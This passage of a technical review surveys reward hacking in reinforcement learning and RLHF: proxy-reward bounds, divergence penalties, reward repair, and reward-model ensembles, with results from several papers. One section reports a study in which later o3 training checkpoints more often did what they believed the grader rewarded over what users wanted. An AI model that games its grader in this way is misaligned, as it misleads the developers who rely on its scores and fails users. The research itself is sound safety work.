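*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines an approximate version of exploitability for world models. Two models count as $\varepsilon$-exploitable only if, for some pair of policies, each model assigns a higher value to a different policy, by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the two models' probabilities for what happens next never differ by more than 0.01. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the paper's bound rules out disagreements larger than about 0.83, where the highest possible value is 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is about 50 out of 100, since a model that is accurate at each step can still be badly wrong about long plans.

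A similar bound holds for rewards. If the proxy and the true reward never differ by more than $c$ in any state, a policy's values under the two differ by at most $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the policy that is best under the proxy falls short of the true optimum by at most $2c/(1-\gamma)$. But a useful $c$ is hard to find. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) points out that in many realistic cases of hacking, the two rewards are arbitrarily far apart in some states.

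### Hacking relative to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues also reject the definition of Skalse and colleagues as too restrictive for the proxies people actually use. In their account, a designer pictures some typical behaviour and picks a proxy that tracks the goal under that behaviour. In a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when everyone drives normally. But a policy trained on average speed alone learns to block the on-ramps, so that cars on the motorway speed up while those on the ramps never arrive.

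Their definition calls a reward function a proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that a *reference policy* visits. The proxy is hackable if some policy that is optimal under it has a lower true value than the reference policy. The first condition excludes the negative of the true reward, which isn't a plausible proxy. Under the second, overoptimization doesn't count as hacking until the policy's true value falls below the reference policy's. On the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues, with the original model as the reference policy, this happens only at twice the distance at which the true reward peaks.

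The definition leads to a guarantee. Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and call them $z$ (true) and $\tilde z$ (proxy). Then

$$\tilde z = r z + \sqrt{1-r^2}\, w,$$

where $w$ is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward. The average of $w$ is 0 under the reference policy. A new policy $\pi$ can raise it, but by no more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Here $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's visit counts have moved from the reference policy's. It is the average, over the new policy's visits, of how many times more often that policy makes such a visit, minus 1. Rearranging gives the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues:

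$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[z] \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde z] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Suppose $r = 0.8$, the new policy scores 1.5 standard deviations higher on the proxy, and $\chi^2 = 4$. The penalty is $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, so the true reward has risen by at least $0.3/0.8 \approx 0.38$ standard deviations.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which applies even to policies close to a reference policy. The proxy can still misrank two policies near the reference when both beat the reference. But the guarantee is weak for poor proxies. The proxy gain is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the bound is positive only if the policy achieves more than a fraction $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of that maximum. This fraction is 60 percent for $r = 0.8$ and 99.5 percent for $r = 0.1$.

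The theorem suggests replacing the usual KL penalty with a penalty on the chi-squared divergence between visit counts. The usual penalty compares action probabilities, and small changes can add up. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the reference policy but let the patient's glucose move far outside the healthy range. Chi-squared also penalizes rare behaviour much more heavily, because it grows exponentially with the log ratio of visit counts, while KL grows roughly in proportion to it.

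Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
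| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | n/a |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty did worse than the reference policy every time. The chi-squared penalty helped most in the glucose task, where the KL penalty did not help. For the language model, the difference between the two penalties was small, less than the variation among the KL runs. A chatbot's answer counts as a single step, so visit counts and action probabilities are equivalent there, and only the choice of divergence can matter. This would not hold for agents that act over many steps. All these results use the penalty weight that gave each method the highest true reward, which a designer could not measure so easily in practice.

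A penalty keeps the flawed proxy and limits how far the policy can exploit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to fix the proxy instead. Their method repeatedly trains a policy on the handwritten reward plus a learned correction, which it updates using preferences between the policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. When the proxy has ranked a pair wrongly, the method is biased towards lowering the worse behaviour's score rather than raising the better one's, on the theory that most flawed rewards score some behaviour too highly.

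On the four tasks above that did not involve a language model, the method matched or beat every alternative by the end of training, usually with far fewer preferences. It also beat its reference policy on all four. However, the preferences came from the true reward function rather than from people. In the glucose task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse again.

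Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This rules out hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. It also makes the repaired reward unhackable in the original sense, but only when the learned policy and the reference are the only policies considered, so unhackability requires just one comparison. The proof assumes noiseless preferences over every pair of trajectories and a repaired reward that fits all those preferences.

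### Low training error and high regret

A learned reward function can have low error on its training data and still produce a bad policy when optimised. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), which Krueger and Skalse wrote with four co-authors, studies this problem. *Regret* is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy that training produces.

A reward model with low training error can still produce a bad policy, because training error is an average over the data and optimisation can move the policy to places where the data are thin. Suppose a chatbot's ordinary answers have true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. One answer in 10,000 is nonsense with a true score of 0, but the reward model gives it 2. The average error is only 0.0002, and the correlation with the true score is about 0.998. Yet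 the policy that maximises the reward model's score gives the nonsense answer every time. Its true value is 0 when the best possible is 1, so the regret is as large as it can be.

The bound from Laidlaw and colleagues correctly flags the problem here. Always giving the nonsense answer makes it 10,000 times as common, so $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about 100. The penalty is then 6.9 standard deviations, which exceeds the proxy gain of 5.2.

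More accurate training would eventually prevent this failure, but it would take an unrealistic amount of preference data. For the nonsense to beat the best ordinary answer, the reward model must overrate the nonsense, underrate the best answer, or both, by a total of at least 1. If every answer appears in the data with probability at least $p$, these errors add at least $p$ to the average error, so an average error below $p$ rules the failure out. For a language model, $p$ is tiny because there are so many different answers it can write.

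Krueger had earlier worked on a related failure with McKinney, Duan and colleagues. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* reports "relearning failures", which occur when a learned reward that has trained one agent is reused to train a new one from scratch. They appeared in both simple tabular environments and continuous control tasks. A reward model trained alongside an agent is trained mostly on that agent's behavior, and a new agent may behave differently. Good performance by the first agent is therefore weak evidence that the reward captures what people wanted.

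### Reward-seeking in trained models

In 2022 Skalse and colleagues wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice, given some care. More recent work looks for a related trait in trained models, *reward-seeking*, which means doing whatever the model believes its grader rewards. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a helpful one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) train a model on synthetic documents that teach it that the grader rewards one thing and the user or developer wants another. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains that teaching the model only about the grader would not be enough, because a model that learns its grader rewards a certain coding style might adopt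 it on the assumption that the user likes it too. The team, most of them at the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader rewards, rather than what the user or developer wants. This is not yet reward hacking, since a grader can reward the right things. But a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader could exploit a flaw in the proxy directly, whereas earlier systems, like the one playing the boat game, had to find such flaws by trial and error.

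## The ensemble experiment and later tests of it

Coste and colleagues train several reward models and combine their scores, on the theory that when one model scores an answer too highly, the others often will not. The combined score is still a learned proxy, so Theorem 1 gives no reason to think it is unhackable.

### Three ways to combine scores

Let $R_i(q,a)$ be the score that member $i$ of an ensemble of $k$ reward models gives to answer $a$ to prompt $q$. The simplest rule takes the mean,

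$$R_\mu(q,a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} R_i(q,a).$$

*Worst-case optimization* (WCO) takes the lowest score,

$$R_{\mathrm{WCO}}(q,a) = \min_i R_i(q,a),$$

and *uncertainty-weighted optimization* (UWO) subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance among the members from their mean:

$$R_{\mathrm{UWO}}(q,a) = R_\mu(q,a) - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_i \bigl(R_i(q,a) - R_\mu(q,a)\bigr)^2.$$

Suppose answer A is mediocre but one of five members badly overrates it, answer B is slightly better, and answer C is nonsense that all five overrate.

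| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | WCO | UWO, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2.5 from each | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 6 from each | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Between A and B, the mean picks A, while WCO and UWO pick B. If C is available, every rule picks C. WCO works as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer, but every member overrates C.

UWO gives A a score of 1, which is lower than any member's. If the fifth member had also given A a 2, UWO would have given it 2, so raising one member's score lowered the total. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, explain this oddity with a formula that covers all three rules:

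$$-\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-R_i/\tau}\right).$$

The full formula gives the lowest value that an adversary can achieve by shifting weight between the members, if $\tau$ is added to the value for each nat of KL divergence from equal weights. A very large $\tau$ gives the mean and a very small one gives WCO. UWO with $\lambda = 1/(2\tau)$ matches the formula exactly if the scores are normally distributed, which A's are not. With $\tau = 1$, the full formula gives A about 2.2.

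Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\tau$ to the weight of the KL penalty by default. At the penalty of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used with PPO, $\lambda$ would be 50, a hundred times the 0.5 in the example. Hahami and colleagues also point out that a variance estimated from five members is typically off by about 71 percent. Their formula explains what the rules have in common, but they did not test the default on trained models.

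Each member's scale also has its own arbitrary zero point. This is harmless when the scores are averaged, because it shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount. But WCO uses only the lowest score, so a member that adds 3 to every score will rarely affect it. In *Helping or Herding?*, a Google study, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fix this with a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero.

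### Five reward models that differ in their random seed

Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy from Pythia, a family of open language models. After fine-tuning on 10,000 demonstrations, it generated two answers to each of 46,000 instructions. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback. Because human annotators often disagree, the team also made a second version of the data with 25 percent of the gold model's labels flipped.

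They trained proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They trained the five members of each ensemble on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Splitting the data between members would have made them more varied, but also less accurate.

With best-of-n sampling and 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30 percent above the single-model average on clean labels and about 75 percent above it on noisy ones. (The abstract says up to 70 percent.) Only the mean ensemble rule overoptimized, and only on noisy labels. The result on clean labels is weak evidence, because Coste and colleagues had trouble producing overoptimization there even with single models. Their limit of 12,500 answers per prompt applied too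 little optimization pressure.

Loss on held-out comparisons did not predict which single reward models would overoptimize. The model with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. A developer could therefore not have avoided the problem by training five reward models and keeping the one with the lowest loss.

The ensembles were less effective under PPO. Without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score, and the score did not fall when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to lower its final gold score. However, in the main PPO comparison, they chose each method's penalty by its final gold score, which a developer would not have.

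Percentage gains depend on where the gold scale has its zero, so win rates are easier to interpret. On noisy labels, the final UWO answer beat the single-model answer on 58.2 percent of prompts with best-of-n and 63.0 percent with PPO, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The choice of rule hardly mattered for best-of-n at this size, with win rates of 57.8 percent for the mean and 58.3 percent for WCO. It mattered more for PPO: with the smallest reward models, the mean's win rate was only 50.8 percent, while UWO's was 59.0 percent.

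The members' disagreement during PPO suggests why. With noisy labels, the variance among their scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting level when the policy trained on the mean, but rose only about 20 percent under UWO. Coste and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy trained on the mean was exploiting individual members that overrated its answers. That is plausible, but UWO penalizes variance directly, so the low variance does not by itself show that the scores were accurate.

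Going from three members to four made a noticeable difference, and a fifth added little. Ensembles helped at all three reward model sizes, including the largest, where the reward models were almost as big as the policy. With best-of-n, UWO had a win rate of 73.8 percent at that size. Adding members also takes less compute than using a larger reward model, because it repeats only the fine-tuning and not the compute-intensive pretraining.

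One sample prompt asks for the closest airport to Seattle. The PPO policy trained on a single reward model names the right airport but then repeatedly says that it is a major hub. The UWO policy's answer is less repetitive but places the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. The ensemble reduced the repetition, an obvious symptom of overoptimization, but did not make the small policy truthful.

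### Errors that all the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues asked whether five reward models that start from the same pretrained network are different enough to make a useful ensemble. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay true to a news article. The first two tasks used human preferences. A larger T5 reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model judged the results.

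The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but their scores diverged on answers that one of them had selected. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave them 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. The models with the same pretraining therefore shared about half of the selecting model's excess over the models with different pretraining. Fine-tuning with a new seed leaves intact most of what a network learned in pretraining, including features that lead it to misjudge unfamiliar answers.

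Ensembles of differently pretrained models therefore did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, the kind that Coste and colleagues used. For the same summaries, the selected answer beat the unoptimized policy's answer 90.0 percent of the time with the first kind, 87.3 percent with the second, and 85.3 percent with a single model. All three rates are high, and the second kind, which takes less compute to train, gained only 2 points over a single model.

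These results also give less support to cautious rules. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the minimum across differently pretrained members gave 88.3 percent. Ensembles also did not always prevent overoptimization in reinforcement learning. When Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL penalty on the Reddit task from 0.1 to 0.01 with the smallest reward models, the judge's score fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single model and from −0.37 to −0.82 with the mean of an ensemble of differently pretrained models.

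Some errors survived because all the members made them:

- About 8 percent of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training against the ensemble, about half were.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors.

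These are real examples of answer C. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization can lead the policy to produce answers far from that data, where every ensemble member errs in the same direction.

Coste and colleagues' experiment probably understates this problem, because a preference for long answers in the gold model would count as correct. They also added random label noise, whereas real annotators may share a bias that every reward model then learns.

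Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put numbers on shared error. Suppose each of $k$ members makes errors with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two members have correlation $r$. The error of their mean then has variance

$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,r\right).$$

With five members and $r = 0.5$, this is $0.6\,s^2$, the same as for $1/0.6 \approx 1.7$ independent members. Even infinitely many members with this correlation would do no better than two independent ones. The formula fits the small gain that Coste and colleagues saw from a fifth member, but not the clear gain from a fourth, since by the formula three members are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones and four to 1.6.

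Averaging the reward models' scores leaves some error, and choosing the highest-scoring answer magnifies it. If the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the ensemble overrates the highest-scoring of $n$ answers by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average, where $v$ is the variance of the mean's error. For $n = 12{,}500$, this limit is about $4.3s$ for one reward model, where $s$ is the standard deviation of a single model's error. It is about $3.4s$ for five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and $1.9s$ for five whose errors are independent.

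The members' average disagreement, measured by the variance in the UWO formula, is

$$s^2\,\frac{k-1}{k}\,(1-r).$$

The expected disagreement among an ensemble's members and the variance of their mean's error add up to $s^2$, the variance of each member's error. In an ensemble of five, as the correlation between members' errors rises from 0.5 to 0.9, disagreement falls from $0.4\,s^2$ to $0.08\,s^2$ while the variance of the mean's error rises from $0.6\,s^2$ to $0.92\,s^2$. The members can therefore agree more closely even as their mean becomes less reliable.

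No way of combining the ensemble members' scores can reveal an error that all the members share. If an answer were 3 points better and every member overrated it by 3 points less, the scores would be the same. Distinguishing an excellent answer from one that every member overrates therefore requires outside evidence, such as a human check or a test that verifies the answer.

Afrin and Shihab also tried six ways of using five existing reward models to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Using the mean score led to a correct answer on 12 of 120 test problems, while using the minimum score and using a disagreement penalty each led to 13. These differences are too small to show which rule is best. In a separate audit, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

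### Ensembles against newer methods

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable comparison for ensembles. Its method, SignCert-PO, uses a single reward model. For each prompt the policy writes eight answers, and training normally makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. SignCert-PO calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move an answer to the other side of the average. If a small change would be enough, the method reduces that answer's influence on training or reverses it.

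The table gives the percentage of answers that a gold model preferred to a reference answer. TL;DR is the Reddit summarization task, and Qwen2.5 is another family of open models.

| Task and policy | Before training | Single reward model | UWO, three members | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
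| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

UWO did worse than a single reward model in every summarization test, and with the smallest policy it did worse than no training at all. On AlpacaFarm, the source of the instructions that Coste and colleagues used, it beat the single model, but it only kept the policy from getting worse, without improving it much.

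Ono and colleagues' version of UWO differed from Coste and colleagues' in using three members instead of five, subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance, and training with an algorithm other than PPO. Their members were also smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size comparable, but larger members did no better (5.9 percent for the smallest policy). Most of the UWO figures come from a single run. Eisenstein and colleagues, who also subtracted the standard deviation, found that ensembles beat single models on the same summarization task, so the poor result may depend on details of the setup. Even so, it shows that a developer cannot safely add UWO without testing it.

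*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the worst-case idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains no separate reward model. Its method, PEPO, trains several DPO policies on separate parts of the data, then favours answers that have a reasonable probability under every policy. PEPO beat the starting model on 76.1 percent of prompts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The better of two rival methods reached 70.7 and 82.8 percent.

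Barla and colleagues split the data among the ensemble members, which Coste and colleagues had decided against. Two or three members were enough to stop overoptimization. On two of the models, adding more members made the results worse, as expected, because each member had less data. Barla and colleagues did not compare PEPO with an ensemble of reward models. They tested policies with up to 34 billion parameters, compared with 1.4 billion in the original experiment. As in the other language-model experiments described here, no people judged the final answers.

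Coste and colleagues also left their reward models unchanged throughout training and asked whether ensembles would still help if developers retrained them on fresh feedback. Ono and colleagues retrained a single reward model, without an ensemble, at intervals on the policy's latest answers. The smallest policy's win rate rose from 21.0 to 57.6 percent, almost as high as with SignCert-PO. They did not report results for a retrained ensemble.

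Robert Kirk, who co-wrote the ensemble paper, returned to the question of retraining in Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used the same gold model and ran four rounds, each with new preferences, a new reward model and more policy training. Overoptimization tended to decrease each round, especially when each new reward model learned from the preferences of all rounds so far. For most methods the gains diminished after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design they tried.
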